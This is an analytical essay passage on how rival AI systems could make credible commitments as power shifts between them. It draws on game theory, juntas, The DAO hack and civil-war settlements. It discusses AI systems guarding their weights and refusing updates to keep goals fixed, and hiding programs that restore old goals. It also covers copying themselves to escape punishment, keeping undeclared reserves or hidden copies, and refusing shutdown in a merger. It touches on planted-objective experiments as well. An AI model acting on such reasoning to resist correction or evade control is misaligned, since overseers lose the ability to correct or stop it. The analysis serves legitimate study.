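It is more useful to call a change irreversible if undoing it would use more output than it gains for anyone able to undo it. If breaking the lock on the rising party's rule takes one round of output, the rule is irreversible after a rise to 0.7, when breaking the deal gains 0.4 rounds, but reversible after a rise to 0.95, when it gains 4.4. Breaking the lock will probably also take less output as the rising party gets better at it, so the lock has to be strong enough to withstand the party's later abilities.

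After an agent changes its goals, it no longer wants to undo the binding. A developer who has saved the old version, a thief who has stolen it, or an unchanged copy running elsewhere may still want to. An inactive backup is less dangerous than a running copy because it needs computers to run on, and the changed agent would not let the backup use its own. The danger is much greater if whoever holds the backup also controls the hardware, as the developers of current models normally do.

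Before changing its goals, an agent might also hide a program near its code that later restores the old ones. Miller and colleagues expect the changed agent to use resources searching for such a program, because it would hate to change back. In the story that opens their paper, an AI system remembers not having been intelligent enough to build one, but it cannot rule out that its former self planted false memories. It considers destroying itself but decides that the risk is too small to justify it. The doubt that remains after such precautions makes partners trust the change less. As with a hidden ally, an agent that sincerely expects to keep the peace may be wrong.

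Experiments on planted objectives give some idea of how secure a trained disposition is in current models. Further training was enough to install the hidden behaviours in AuditBench, and the work on reference feature atlases was able to switch its planted objectives off again. Someone with full access to a model can therefore install such objectives or switch them off. A binding between rivals that consisted of trained goals would be only as secure as access to the system's weights.

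Neither experiment measured whether a disposition survives long ordinary training, or whether a model would act to protect it. The results also apply only partly to an agent that binds itself willingly. The objectives were narrow and came from a small amount of extra training, so they may be easier to remove than goals that shape everything a system does. The models also could not defend their objectives, whereas an agent that wanted to keep its commitment could guard its weights, test itself after every update and refuse changes that weakened the commitment. On the other hand, the experiments did not test what happens when a model becomes more powerful and then has a reason to drop its objective. In that situation, an agent bound only by a rule would itself be trying to remove the rule, so its earlier willingness would offer no protection.

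### Missing the intended goal, and losing it later

Omohundro, like Miller and colleagues, mostly writes as if an agent could edit its goals directly. An AI system that learned its goals through training would have to change them through more training, which is less precise. Salib describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that merely coincided with the intended goal during training.

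His example is a system rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Researchers then put the system in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had apparently come to value keys at least as much as chests.

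A rising party that sincerely tried to train itself to keep the peace could fail in the same way, by learning only to avoid attacks it would probably lose. Both it and its rival would then be mistaken about its goals. Salib thinks such failures are likely by default, partly because many other goals fit the training equally well and partly because concrete goals are easier to plan around than abstract ones. The chest experiment involved a small system in a simple game, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how often a far more capable system would make the same mistake.

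Even a goal that starts out right can change. Omohundro mentions an agent that loves books until a random error, or a suggestion from an arsonist, leaves it wanting to burn them. An agent that protects its goals will check for such changes, but it may have to do so successfully many times. Suppose the rising party updates itself 100 times while power is shifting, and each update independently has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the commitment. The commitment then has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving all 100. After a rise to 0.95, the declining party needs to be 97 per cent confident that the commitment will survive, so each update would need a 99.97 per cent chance of preserving it. The commitment is needed because the rising party is gaining power, and if it gains that power by updating itself, each update also risks removing the commitment.

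New situations cause a different problem, since a goal may stay unchanged and still not cover them. A rising party that dislikes breaking the agreement could still keep all the output of new factories that the agreement does not cover. The parties can settle in advance the questions they foresee. Miller and colleagues note that an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false need not change its goals when someone proves the conjecture. The parties could likewise agree in advance on the share each would get if output doubled.

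They can't do this for questions they don't yet have the concepts to ask. An agent may discover that part of its goal doesn't refer to anything, which is called an ontological crisis. Miller and colleagues mention an AI system that wants to send as many souls as possible to heaven and then learns that heaven doesn't exist. The rising party's commitment refers to "the declining party", "output" and "attack", and the meaning of each term could become unclear. Its rival might split into a thousand copies with slightly different goals. Influencing what the rival learns might prove more effective than destroying its computers, yet not resemble anything the parties had called an attack. An agent that still wants most of the output for itself would have a motive to choose the reading that requires it to give up the least, even if it sincerely wanted to keep its word.

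### Why an agent cannot easily vouch for its successor

The rising party may grow by building a successor and handing over its resources. It then has to establish, perhaps by proof, that the successor will keep the agreement. It cannot check every future action in advance, because the successor is supposed to think of actions that the rising party could not. It could instead require the successor to prove that each action respects the agreement before taking it, but this approach runs into a difficulty that researchers call the Löbian obstacle.

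1. To trust this arrangement, the rising party has to prove that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
2. If both use the same proof system, the rising party has to prove inside that system that its proofs about safety are always correct.
3. By Löb's theorem, which earlier helped two FairBots cooperate, the system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can prove anyway.
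4. The rising party can't already prove the safety of actions it has not thought of, so it cannot prove the general claim.

It can prove the claim for a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but that successor could trust only a still weaker one, and so on. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* notes that fully understandable successors become weaker and weaker. "Weaker" here means able to prove less, so such a successor might still be faster, have better hardware and win more wars.

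The obstacle arises only when a successor chooses actions by its own reasoning, which is the main reason to build one. A device that sends 0.46 of each factory's output to the declining party does not reason about safety, and the rising party can prove what it does by examining it. The declining party also needs only 63 or 97 per cent confidence, not a proof, and tests and experience might provide that confidence even where Löb's theorem rules out certainty.

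The 2017 post connects this obstacle to cooperation between rivals. An agent has to predict another agent as complex as itself both when it cooperates and when it builds a successor. The post therefore suggests that an agent might as well evaluate a proposed self-modification with the code it uses for dealing with other agents. A good theory of cooperation between AI systems would then also be a theory of stable self-modification, so neither problem could be much easier than the other. The post also suggests, without proof, that the proof-based cooperation of programs like FairBot might lead to a way past the Löbian obstacle.

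If the link holds, the declining party can infer something about its rival from how the rival has changed itself. A rival that has rewritten itself many times without losing its goals has presumably found a good way to check other agents, and could perhaps use it to make its own commitments checkable. If it grew without such a method, it has been taking large risks with its own goals, and neither side can predict what those goals will become.

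Commenters pointed out that a creator can see its successor's real code and, before releasing the successor, run it in a simulated world without any memory of the world outside. A rival may be unable to do either. One commenter thought only an extreme difference in intelligence could overcome the creator's advantage. Another replied that human parents have at best a hazy idea of what their children will want, and that a successor becomes a separate agent as soon as it has experiences its creator does not observe.

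A commenter in the discussion also distinguished gradual improvements, such as adding hardware or connecting modules, from creating a new agent. Gradual changes are safer but bring smaller returns. The commenter argued that most agents would prefer them, but that an early AI system in an arms race would take the riskier route of creating a new agent because it was short of time. A party in a power struggle is under the same time pressure, so it may build successors it cannot vouch for.

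### Whether an AI system would want to improve itself

Salib argues from the problem of successors that AI systems would often refuse to improve themselves. People fear highly capable AI because its goals may differ from theirs and because almost any goal gives it reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown. An AI system considering building a more capable one has the same reasons to fear it.

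Salib gives several reasons why giving the new system the original's goal might not avoid the danger. If the goal refers to the system itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend", an exact copy is a competitor. If the new system is instead trained on the same objective as the original, the two may learn different goals from it. The original might care about bending metal into paperclips while its more efficient successor cares about casting them. The original can't simply copy its learned goals across, because they are spread over billions of parameters that it may be unable to interpret. It runs the same risk if it retrains itself instead of building a separate system. Moving to faster hardware is safer, though Salib thinks that even a large increase in speed could change a system's priorities.

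Whether an AI system holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognise the risk, make the improvement and give the improved system the right goals. Salib expects systems to usually gain these abilities in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can follow the arguments about AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment, the problem of giving a capable system the intended goals. He reports that GPT-4 could explain the risks, including the risk one AI system poses to another, but was not yet very good at machine learning research. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems can influence it. The evidence from GPT-4 is old, and a model that can explain a danger will not necessarily act to avoid it. Salib acknowledges that people can also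 keep improving AI systems regardless of what the systems would prefer.

If he is right, a system that feared its own successor would have its own reason to keep a promise not to grow. This matters for the shifting-power game because Chadefaux's bargain, in which the rising party gives up some future strength, is hard to make credible when a system grows through research on itself.

But a system may still build a successor even if it fears that the successor won't share its goals. Suppose the rising party can stay at its present strength and keep 0.45 of the output, worth 9 rounds, or build a successor with a 0.95 chance of winning a war, worth 15.2 if the successor shares its goals and nothing if it does not. Building the successor is the better choice if the rising party is more than about 59 per cent sure that its goals will carry over. Competition lowers this threshold. If a rival's growth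 is about to cut the rising party's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.05, the value of going without a successor falls from 6.4 to 0.8. A successor that would keep the chance at 0.4 is then worth building even if the goals have only a 13 per cent chance of carrying over.

Salib anticipates this kind of race and argues that AI systems might agree to hold back where people cannot, because they might show each other their code or be copies that can predict one another. This argument assumes that AI systems can make verifiable commitments, so it cannot show that the commitment problem is easy. Salib also concedes that understanding the relevant code may be a hard interpretability problem. He expects coordination to be easier when few systems can improve themselves, since the first would have nobody to coordinate with and a handful would find it fairly easy. He thinks the restraint could break down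 as people build more such systems.

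## Who enforces the commitment once one party has grown stronger

Unless a change of goals has reliably removed the rising party's wish to break the agreement, something outside that party has to make breaking the agreement worse for it than keeping it. This enforcement has to work after the party has grown stronger, when it has the most to gain from breaking the agreement and the others are least able to hurt it.

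### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the rising party has promised the declining party just enough to prevent a war today. If it later escapes the promise, it gains the shortfall in every remaining round. That adds up to 0.25 rounds of output after a rise to 0.7 and 4.25 after a rise to 0.95. Let *s* be the shortfall per round, *L* the loss that enforcers could impose and *q* the chance that they would impose it. The promise holds if

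*qL* > *s*/(1 − δ)

A rational breaker picks the moment when this condition is hardest to meet, so the enforcers must be able to meet it when the rising party is at its strongest. If they are only 50 per cent likely to act, they must be able to take 0.5 rounds of output after a rise to 0.7 and 8.5 rounds after a rise to 0.95. A punishment that takes ten rounds to arrive must be about two thirds larger, because later losses count for less. The enforcers also cannot take more than the breaker has. After a rise to 0.95, a war leaves the breaker with 15.2 rounds of output on average, so even enforcers able to take everything would have to be at least 28 per cent likely to do it. After a rise to 0.7, a likelihood of about 2 per cent would be enough.

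The enforcers also become weaker relative to the party they have to punish as it grows. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength in the war. The declining party's strength stays at 3, and the rising party starts at 2, so its chance is 0.4. It must grow to 7 to have a chance of 0.7, and to 57 to have a chance of 0.95. War stops being attractive to it if the declining party's allies bring its chance back down to about 0.68. If the rising party has a strength of 7, the allies need a strength of only about 0.23, less than a tenth of the declining party's. If it has 57, they need about 23, nearly eight times the declining party's strength.

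Some deals need no enforcer. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) lets one country withdraw an offer after its opponent has accepted it. The country may still keep the deal, even though acceptance shows that the opponent is weak. Suppose each country would win a war with probability 0.5, and the opponent's cost of fighting is either 0.1 or 0.3. If the higher cost is likely enough, the first country does best to demand 0.8 of what is in dispute, which only a high-cost opponent accepts. Such an opponent would not give up more than 0.8, so the first country has nothing to gain by withdrawing the offer. Neither country's chance of winning changes in this model. In the shifting-power game, the problem arises because those chances change, and enforcers have to compensate for that change.

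### Whether the other members can check the strongest

The other members of the coalition are the obvious enforcers. Suppose the common opponent is gone, three AI systems remain with strengths 5, 3 and 3, and, for simplicity, the stronger side always wins. If the strongest system breaks the agreement, the other two can unite and defeat it with a combined strength of 6. If it grows to 7, they can no longer stop it. (If the odds of winning were proportional to strength, the pair would still win 46 per cent of the time.) The pair therefore has to act before the strongest system passes 6, possibly before it has broken the agreement.

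If three AI systems have strengths of 5, 3 and 3, the two weaker ones may fail to unite against the strongest. Each would prefer the other to do the fighting, and the strongest can offer one of them a share of the other's holdings. If the three divide a total output of 1 in proportion to strength, the strongest gets about 0.45 and each of the others about 0.27. A war that destroys 0.2 leaves 0.8 for the strongest and its new ally to share. The strongest could keep 0.49 and give the ally 0.31, so both would gain at the third system's expense.

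But once the third member is gone, the ally faces the strongest alone, 3 against 5. The strongest can then take back the 0.31, just as A could seize B's compensation in Wei Dai's example, so an ally that foresees this refuses the bribe.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin study this kind of reasoning in their work on juntas, small groups that rule a country by force. In the simplest version of their theory, members who together hold more than half of a junta's strength can eliminate the rest, and no promise prevents the survivors from then doing the same to one another. A group lasts if no smaller group within it could take over and also last.

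When only two members of unequal strength remain, the stronger eliminates the weaker. This can protect a group of three. With strengths of 5, 3.1 and 2.9, any two members could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part. All three survive without a binding agreement. With strengths of 5, 3 and 3, the strongest is in danger because the two equal members could eliminate it, and neither could then eliminate the other. With strengths of 7, 3 and 3, the strongest has more than half of the total and can eliminate the others alone.

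The protection fails when the members foresee growth. Suppose everyone knows that the member with 5 will soon have 7. If the other two do nothing, they will both lose everything later. If they attack together now and win, the member with 3.1 can then eliminate the one with 2.9. The weakest member loses either way, so it has no reason to help unless its partner can bind itself to leave it alone after the war. Enforcement against the strongest member depends on a commitment between the enforcers, which raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

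Self-binding code could solve this problem, but the strongest member can use the same code. If it can bind itself to let an ally keep 0.31, the ally no longer has a reason to refuse the bribe. The two weaker members could outbid this with a binding pact to eliminate the strongest and keep 0.4 each. The strongest could then offer one of them 0.5 and keep 0.3, rather than get nothing. Whichever pair agrees, the member left out can make a better offer to one of the two. Binding deals therefore don't favour the enforcers over the party they are supposed to restrain, and the outcome may depend heavily on which pair commits first.

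Comparing political systems, Acemoglu and colleagues similarly find that the ruling coalition is always larger where institutions are weak than in democracies, where a bare majority forms. Members who can rely on their partners can safely leave others out. Dependable bindings among AI systems might also lead to smaller winning coalitions and more excluded members.

Patience has a different effect here than in Powell's model. The economist Gordon Tullock argued that juntas tend to shrink until one ruler is left. Acemoglu and colleagues confirm his reasoning only for members who care little about the future, because they take the immediate gain and ignore their own later elimination. Patient AI systems might therefore hold a coalition together for a long time if their relative strengths stayed the same, but fight as soon as one of them was clearly set to outgrow the rest.

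They also find that members of a junta may try to reduce their own power so as to remain in the ruling coalition. In an example that isn't theirs, suppose four members have strengths of 10, 5, 4 and 3. The three weaker members have a combined strength of 12, so they can eliminate the strongest and form a lasting group. But if the strongest first cuts its strength to 4.5, it can form a lasting group with the members at 4 and 3, who prefer it to the member at 5 because a weaker partner claims a smaller share. In Chadefaux's account, giving up strength may put a party at a disadvantage with others outside the bargain, but here it makes the party a more attractive partner, provided that it can't quickly rebuild what it gave up.

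### An arbitrator that has to keep growing

The members could instead build a separate system to punish breaches. Leskelä mostly considers an arbitrator that only verifies commitments, partly because agents with unusual preferences about rules would accept a verifier more readily than a punisher. She also notes that a world is no longer truly multipolar if a central power can punish everyone.

In the example with strengths of 3 and 57, the arbitrator would need a strength of about 23. More generally, the rising party's opponents together need about 46 per cent of its strength to keep its chance of winning at 0.68. If the declining party stays at 3, the arbitrator has to supply the rest, so it has to grow almost in proportion to the rising party. An arbitrator that punishes, unlike one that only verifies, could never retire, because the rising party would still have a reason to break the agreement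 afterwards.

An arbitrator strong enough to punish may use more output than it saves. If the two parties have strengths of 57 and 3 and the arbitrator has 23, the arbitrator holds about 28 per cent of the total strength. If strength requires a proportional share of output and the arbitrator produces nothing else, it uses more than the 20 per cent of output that a war would destroy. If the parties have strengths of 7 and 3 and the arbitrator has 0.23, it uses only about 2 per cent. An arbitrator that punishes is therefore a sensible solution to small shifts in power but a poor one to large shifts.

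Someone also has to supply the arbitrator's resources, and Leskelä suggests that it could collect them from the agents that expect to benefit. But a declining party with a strength of 3 cannot build an arbitrator with a strength of 23, so most of the resources would have to come from the rising party, which the arbitrator is meant to restrain. The rising party could stop contributing and wait until it had grown stronger than the arbitrator. The arbitrator would have to treat the first missed contribution as a breach and respond while it was still strong enough.

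An arbitrator strong enough to enforce the commitment would itself be a powerful new party. It might side with the rising party or take over, and the members would have to verify its goals with the same imperfect tools they use on each other. Building it jointly helps guard against sabotage by one builder, but not against an error they all miss, such as a goal that changes as the arbitrator grows. Leskelä also suggests that AI laboratories or safety organisations could set up an arbitrator before the systems need it. Starting early would let people test it while it was still weak, but its goals could still change as it grew.

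### Collateral, and code that holds it

A deposit can penalize a breach without an army. The rising party hands over something valuable in round 0 and gets it back only if it keeps the agreement. The deposit must be worth at least as much as the party would gain from a breach. After a rise to 0.95, that is 4.25 rounds of output. The rising party may not have that much, because output arrives only one round at a time.

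A worse difficulty is that the deposit offers hardly any protection against a large shift in power if the rising party can take it back by force. Suppose the party's chance of recovering the deposit equals its chance of winning a war. If that chance rises to 0.7, the party loses the deposit only 30 per cent of the time, so the deposit has to be worth about 0.84 rounds. If it rises to 0.95, the party loses the deposit only 5 per cent of the time, so the deposit has to be worth 85 rounds, more than four times everything the two parties have to share.

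A deposit would work better if its holder could destroy it before a rising party that broke the commitment could reach it. The only copy of a decryption key for something the rising party needs would therefore make a better deposit than a warehouse of chips. A deposit that is valuable to the rising party but useless to the holder also removes the holder's incentive to invent a breach to keep it.

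A smart contract might remove the need for a third party to hold the money. It is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and check. The rising party could lock digital money in the contract, which would return it after a set time or pay it to the declining party if a stated condition were met. Bribing one operator or capturing one building would not be enough to release the money.

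People tried something close to this in 2016 with The DAO, an investment fund that consisted of a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Investors put in about 150 million dollars' worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. The fund's terms gave its code precedence over any description of it. On 17 June, someone exploited a mistake in the code, which paid out a withdrawal before reducing the investor's recorded balance. This let the attacker withdraw the same money repeatedly and move about 3.6 million ether, worth some 50 million dollars, into an offshoot of the fund.

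The computers had run the code exactly as written. But the code also kept the money in the offshoot for several weeks, which gave the people who ran Ethereum time to respond. On 20 July, most of them adopted a new version of the software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority rejected the change and continued the old record, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the transfer still stands.

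The DAO case shows that a contract's code binds people only as long as those who run the underlying system keep enforcing it. It also shows that a commitment can fail because its code permits something its programmers never intended. But many independent people had to agree to the change, most of them wanted to undo what they saw as theft, and they argued about it openly first, so the case doesn't show that one strong party can reverse a contract for its own benefit. In a coalition of three AI systems, agreement between two could be enough to reverse a contract.

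Growth can also give a party control over the record itself. In 2016, Ethereum relied on its participants' computing power to decide which transactions to record. Whoever controls most of the computing power behind such a record can keep transactions out of it or reverse recent ones, which could stop a penalty from taking effect. An AI system that grows by acquiring computers would be gaining the computing power needed to do this. Ethereum now relies on deposits of its own currency, so the party would instead need a large share of those deposits.

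Even a secure contract controls only what is recorded on its ledger. It can seize money, but it cannot stop an attack on a factory, and it depends on outside reports of the attack. If the rising party controls the sensors or the people who report the breach, it gets its money back on schedule. And if it wins the war, the currency may be worthless.

### Separate forces and outside guarantees

The parties could make a breach less damaging by keeping their data centres, power supplies and factories separate, with few network connections between them. An attacker would find it harder to capture everything intact. In the running example, if the declining party still proposed the splits, the parties could avoid war without other enforcement provided war would destroy about 21 per cent of the output after a rise to 0.7, or about a third after a rise to 0.95. But the systems would give up whatever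 they gain from sharing equipment, and physical separation does little against an attack through software.

*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) argues that civil wars are so hard to settle because the two sides can't keep separate forces. Between 1940 and 1990, 55 per cent of wars between states ended through negotiation, compared with 20 per cent of civil wars. States can withdraw behind their borders, keep their armies and set up buffer zones, so they may be no worse off than before if the other side cheats. The two sides in a civil war have to merge their armies into one, which leaves each unable to enforce the deal or survive an attack. They may therefore go on fighting even after they have agreed on every political issue.

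Walter's solution is for a third party to guarantee the settlement during this dangerous period. The guarantor needs its own interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish whichever side breaks the deal, and a visible way to show that it will act, such as stationing troops where an attack would hit them.

She tests this on 41 civil wars. In all six with an outside guarantee, the parties reached a settlement that lasted at least five years. Only two of the 35 without one did, Colombia and Yemen, where the rivals had no organised forces of their own to disband and could buy the loyalty of others' troops. Neither easily divisible stakes nor the absence of an ethnic element made a settlement more likely.

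Guarantors may choose the easy cases. To check this, Walter looks only at the 17 wars in which the sides held serious negotiations. All six with a guarantee still ended in settlement, compared with two of the other eleven. She also examines what the negotiators argued about. In Uganda in 1985, the two sides had agreed to share power and create a new army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force and the parties never carried out the terms. In Chad in 1979, the peacekeepers did not arrive on time, and the new government collapsed within months. These cases make the mechanism more believable than a correlation based on six successes would alone.

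Some of the successes look less secure over a longer period. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as one, but most histories date that civil war from 1975 to 1990. Sudan's 1972 settlement rested on a personal promise by the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, detailed power-sharing, and a southern army command split equally between the two sides. The emperor fell from power in 1974, leaving the settlement without its guarantor. By 1983 the Sudanese government was strong enough to dismantle what it had promised. Its president abolished the southern regional government that year, and the war began again.

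Later research disagrees about how much guarantees help. *Securing the Peace*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of a 2010 book by the political scientist Monica Duffy Toft, reports that she analyzed 129 civil wars and found that negotiated settlements were twice as likely as victories to lead to further war. She found no evidence that third-party guarantees made peace more secure, and thought they might even make renewed war more likely. *Window for Peace* (Dwyer 2017) notes that no one had yet systematically studied the process behind such guarantees, so it is hard to say to what extent Walter's guarantors chose promising cases.

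On the other side, Walter, Howard and Fortna (2021) reviewed the statistical studies of peacekeeping in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and found a strong link between peacekeepers and lower violence, though they also set out the limits of this research. The economist Rohner concludes in another review that peacekeeping can play a key role if its organisers coordinate security guarantees, power-sharing and measures to build trust. Part of the disagreement arises because Walter asks whether a guarantee gets the parties to a settlement that survives its first five years, while Toft asks whether war returns later. A guarantee could help produce such a settlement without preventing a later war.

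Evidence from civil wars is most relevant to AI systems that would have to give up separate defences as part of a deal. It suggests that they would hesitate even after agreeing on the terms, and that a small remaining risk could stop them. Walter observes that a disarmament plan that is 95 per cent free of risk may look acceptable on paper but not to the groups who might die. The declining party in the running example would reject the same odds after a rise to 0.95, since it needs 97 per cent confidence. Walter also found that both sides were more willing to carry out a treaty when each could keep weapons the other could see, so AI systems might do better with visible defences than with complete disarmament.

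The comparison fails in two ways that matter more. Walter's guarantors came from outside and were usually far stronger than the combatants. Once a coalition of AI systems has overcome its common opponent, there may be no such outsider left. Walter's guarantors were also needed only until a new government and army were in place. When they left early, as in Laos and Vietnam, fighting soon resumed. Enforcement against a growing AI system has no such end date. It is needed as long as the system is strong enough to gain from a breach, and the need may increase every year.

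Walter finds that detailed power-sharing can partly substitute for outside force. Settlements that included it, as in Sudan, needed only a weak guarantee, while those with vague political terms, as in Lebanon, needed thousands of troops. AI systems could similarly give each member a veto over shared factories, or divide control of essential parts of the production process among members. Either arrangement would reduce the penalty that outsiders have to impose. A rising party also takes longer to become independent of the others than to become stronger than them, but the arrangement stops working once that party can produce everything by itself.

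### Reputation, and punishing a party that can copy itself

A party that breaks one agreement may find it harder to make others. Suppose a good reputation is worth 0.05 rounds of output per round, through trade with members outside the agreement. Over all later rounds, that adds up to 1 round of output. The prospect of losing it deters a breach that gains 0.25 rounds of output but not one that gains 4.25.

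Reputation is least useful when the party breaking a commitment can end all future dealings. Leskelä points out that as the stakes in a competition rise, each agent expects fewer later interactions, because it becomes possible to wipe out the other players. The prospect of losing trade then no longer deters a breach, since nobody would be left to trade with. She adds that agents with long-term goals would mostly behave honestly while the stakes were low, whatever they planned to do later. A long record of keeping small promises is therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep the one on which the peace depends. The rising party would still have some incentive to keep its commitment if some members remained out of its reach or if it expected to meet others later.

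All these penalties work only if the enforcers can find the violator. In the 2019 discussion in which Wei Dai gave his dice example, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that this might be harder with AI systems than with people. A person has one body, so hiding from a government or staying anonymous is difficult, whereas a program that can copy itself to computers anywhere in the world might break an agreement and escape. He added that AI systems may differ from one another much more than humans do, which would make them less predictable to each other.

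If an AI system that breaks the commitment has 100 copies and the enforcers have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, at least one copy will almost certainly survive. The enforcers therefore cannot rely on destroying the system. But copying the program does not copy the data centres, power stations and chip factories that made it strong. If the system wants output, a surviving copy with nowhere to run has lost most of what it could have gained.

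Penalties on equipment and deposits are therefore more dependable than penalties on the program itself. They work best against a system that needs a lot of hardware and can't replace it quickly. They work less well against one that can run unnoticed on other members' computers, because the enforcers would have to shut down their own machines to punish it. A system that mainly wants one copy to survive and rebuild may also accept losing its factories, even if they are worth more than anything it gains from the breach.

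## Replacing the parties with one jointly built successor

In a value handshake, the AI systems replace themselves with a single successor that pursues a weighted compromise of their goals. The rising party no longer exists afterward, so it can't break a promise. Under a deal enforced by penalties, it still exists, still wants most of the output and keeps growing, so the penalties have to keep pace with it.

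### The handshake

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the idea with two superintelligences that meet in space. One, built by humans, wants to turn the universe into paperclips. The other, built by aliens in the Andromeda galaxy, wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both know that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war and the second a 40% chance. Instead of fighting, both overwrite their own programs with a successor whose design they have already agreed on and which makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

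In the running example, the rising party has a 0.4 chance of winning a war and the declining party has a 0.6 chance. A successor that divides its output between their goals in those proportions is better for both than war, which is worth 0.32 to the rising party and 0.48 to the declining one. An ordinary treaty could specify the same split, but the rising party could reopen it once its chance of winning had grown to 0.7 or 0.95. After a handshake, neither party exists any longer, so the rising party cannot threaten war to get a larger share. The declining party's goals keep receiving 0.6 in every round, well above the 0.453 it needs after the shift, so there is no shortfall to make up through enforcement.

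Merging into a joint successor appeals only to a system that cares more about its goals than about its own survival. A system with a goal like Salib's "maximise the metal that I bend" would lose everything it wanted.

Alexander also expects a merged system to use resources better than two neighbours could. Suppose there are 100 units of matter. Half can each be made into two paperclips or one thumbtack, and the other half into one paperclip or two thumbtacks. If one system wanted only paperclips, the other wanted only thumbtacks, and each took half of both kinds of matter, they would make 75 paperclips and 75 thumbtacks. A single successor would use each kind for what it does best and make 100 of each. Separate systems could do the same by trading, but they would have to keep negotiating and might still use part of their output to defend themselves against each other.

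### Moving the resources across

Overwriting two programs at the same instant would require a lot of trust. A participant in the 2017 LessWrong discussion suggested a slower procedure.

1. The two systems bargain over the design of a joint AI, using any means of communication.
2. They build it at a site that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both originals shut down, and the new system pursues their combined goals.

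The participant claimed that neither side would have to prove its rationality to the other, because they could arrange the process so that any deviation by one side would help the other.

To test this with numbers, suppose each party starts with 50 units of resources and moves 5 units per step to the successor. If either party attacks, the successor fights alongside the party that kept the agreement. Assume for now that the side with more resources always wins.

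| Steps completed | Defector | Betrayed party plus successor | Growth the defector needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 55 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 25 | 75 | 3 times |
| 8 | 10 | 90 | 9 times |

The longer a party waits to defect, the worse its position becomes. AI 2027, a scenario about a race between American and Chinese AI systems, relies on the same arithmetic. If one side defects when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it must fight all of its rival's infrastructure and 30 per cent of its own. In the example, the defector is in this position after three steps, when it has 35 units against 65.

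The steps do not have to be small to prevent betrayal. If one party moved all 50 units at once and the other kept its own, the successor would hold 50 against the defector's 50, and the two sides would be as evenly matched as before. Small steps are useful because the parties can test the successor while it controls little. But they have to judge it with the same imperfect inspection methods they use on each other, and its goals have to stay the same as it grows.

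But slow steps leave more time for power to shift. Suppose one party's remaining resources double after the second step. It then has 80 units against 60 and can win a war that it would have lost a moment earlier. The other party can't wait and attack just before the doubling, because the successor would treat it as the defector and it would face 60 units with 40. The transfer therefore creates its own commitment problem, because a party that foresees its rival's doubling does best to attack before the transfer begins, while the two are still level.

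The growing party can reduce the danger by moving its resources sooner. To be no stronger than its opponents after the doubling, it would have to hand over about 17 units in the first two steps instead of 10. It can also teach the successor its method for growing. If the successor's 20 units double as well, the two sides are level at 80. Chadefaux's bargain had a problem because a system can share a better algorithm but can't easily give it up. Here, sharing helps even though the growing party keeps its own copy.

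The same calculation works with the strengths from the running example, where the declining party stays at 3 and the rising party starts at 2. The odds of winning are again proportional to strength, and the successor gives the rising party's goals a share of 0.40. With that share, attacking becomes worthwhile for the rising party once its chance of winning exceeds 0.5. To keep its chance from exceeding that level, the rising party must transfer about 44 per cent of what it has to the successor before growing to 7, or about 92 per cent before growing to 57. These figures fall to about 29 and 47 per cent if what it transfers grows at the same rate as what it keeps. A merger can therefore survive even a very large shift, but the rising party must complete much of the transfer beforehand.

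#### Reserves that nobody declares

A party may also have more than it admits. With 25 hidden units, it would have 65 after the second step, compared with the successor's 60, and could win. After the third step, it would have 60 and the successor 65. A hidden reserve of fixed size is therefore most dangerous early in the transfer. Once the transfer is complete, the reserve would have to grow fourfold to match the successor, even if the successor did not grow.

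AI 2027 adds that once most of a country's infrastructure runs the new system, that infrastructure will itself search for hidden data centres. This makes cheating risky if the successor can find them and the cheater needs a large force to win. The search is less reassuring if the cheater has hidden a weapon that could destroy most of what the successor holds, because the cheater could threaten to use it even with no chance of winning a war.

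A critic of the 2017 procedure could think of some ways to exploit it, but doubted that they included the most effective one. One was for a party to keep running at the final shutdown while the other switched itself off. Drawing on business experience, the critic added that almost every deal involves some cheating, and that the cheating is new each time. If the parties have declared everything, the shutdown is a small risk, because a party that refuses to stop after nine steps holds 5 units against 95. But if that party has a hidden copy and somewhere to run it, finding the copy depends entirely on the successor, since the other party has already shut down.

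Another commenter thought the parties might have to merge before they could bargain. To agree on who would have won a war, they would have to share their hidden information. Each would therefore want a neutral system to control all relevant resources first, so that the other could not exploit what it learned. So the parties would have to start the transfer before agreeing on the successor's goals.

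A merger between some members of a coalition can itself shift power. Suppose again that three systems have strengths of 5, 3 and 3 and that the stronger side wins. If the two weaker ones merge, their successor has a strength of 6, without the risk that one half will betray the other. The strongest member can foresee this, so it has reason to attack before they finish or to demand a place in the merger.

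### Whose strength sets the shares

Alexander's 60–40 mix is based on the parties' odds of winning today. When power is shifting, the parties could instead base the mix on the odds they expect later, or on something in between. In the running example, both parties prefer a successor to a war today if the rising party's goals get between 0.32 and 0.52 of the output.

A successor based on today's odds would give the rising party a share of 0.40, which is inside the range. If that party's chance of winning is due to reach 0.70, a successor based on later strength would leave the declining party 0.30. The declining party would refuse, because it would get 0.48 from fighting now. It would also refuse a compromise halfway between the two rules, which would leave it 0.45. The shares can move at most 40 per cent of the way from today's odds to the later ones, or about 22 per cent if the rising party's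 chance is due to reach 0.95.

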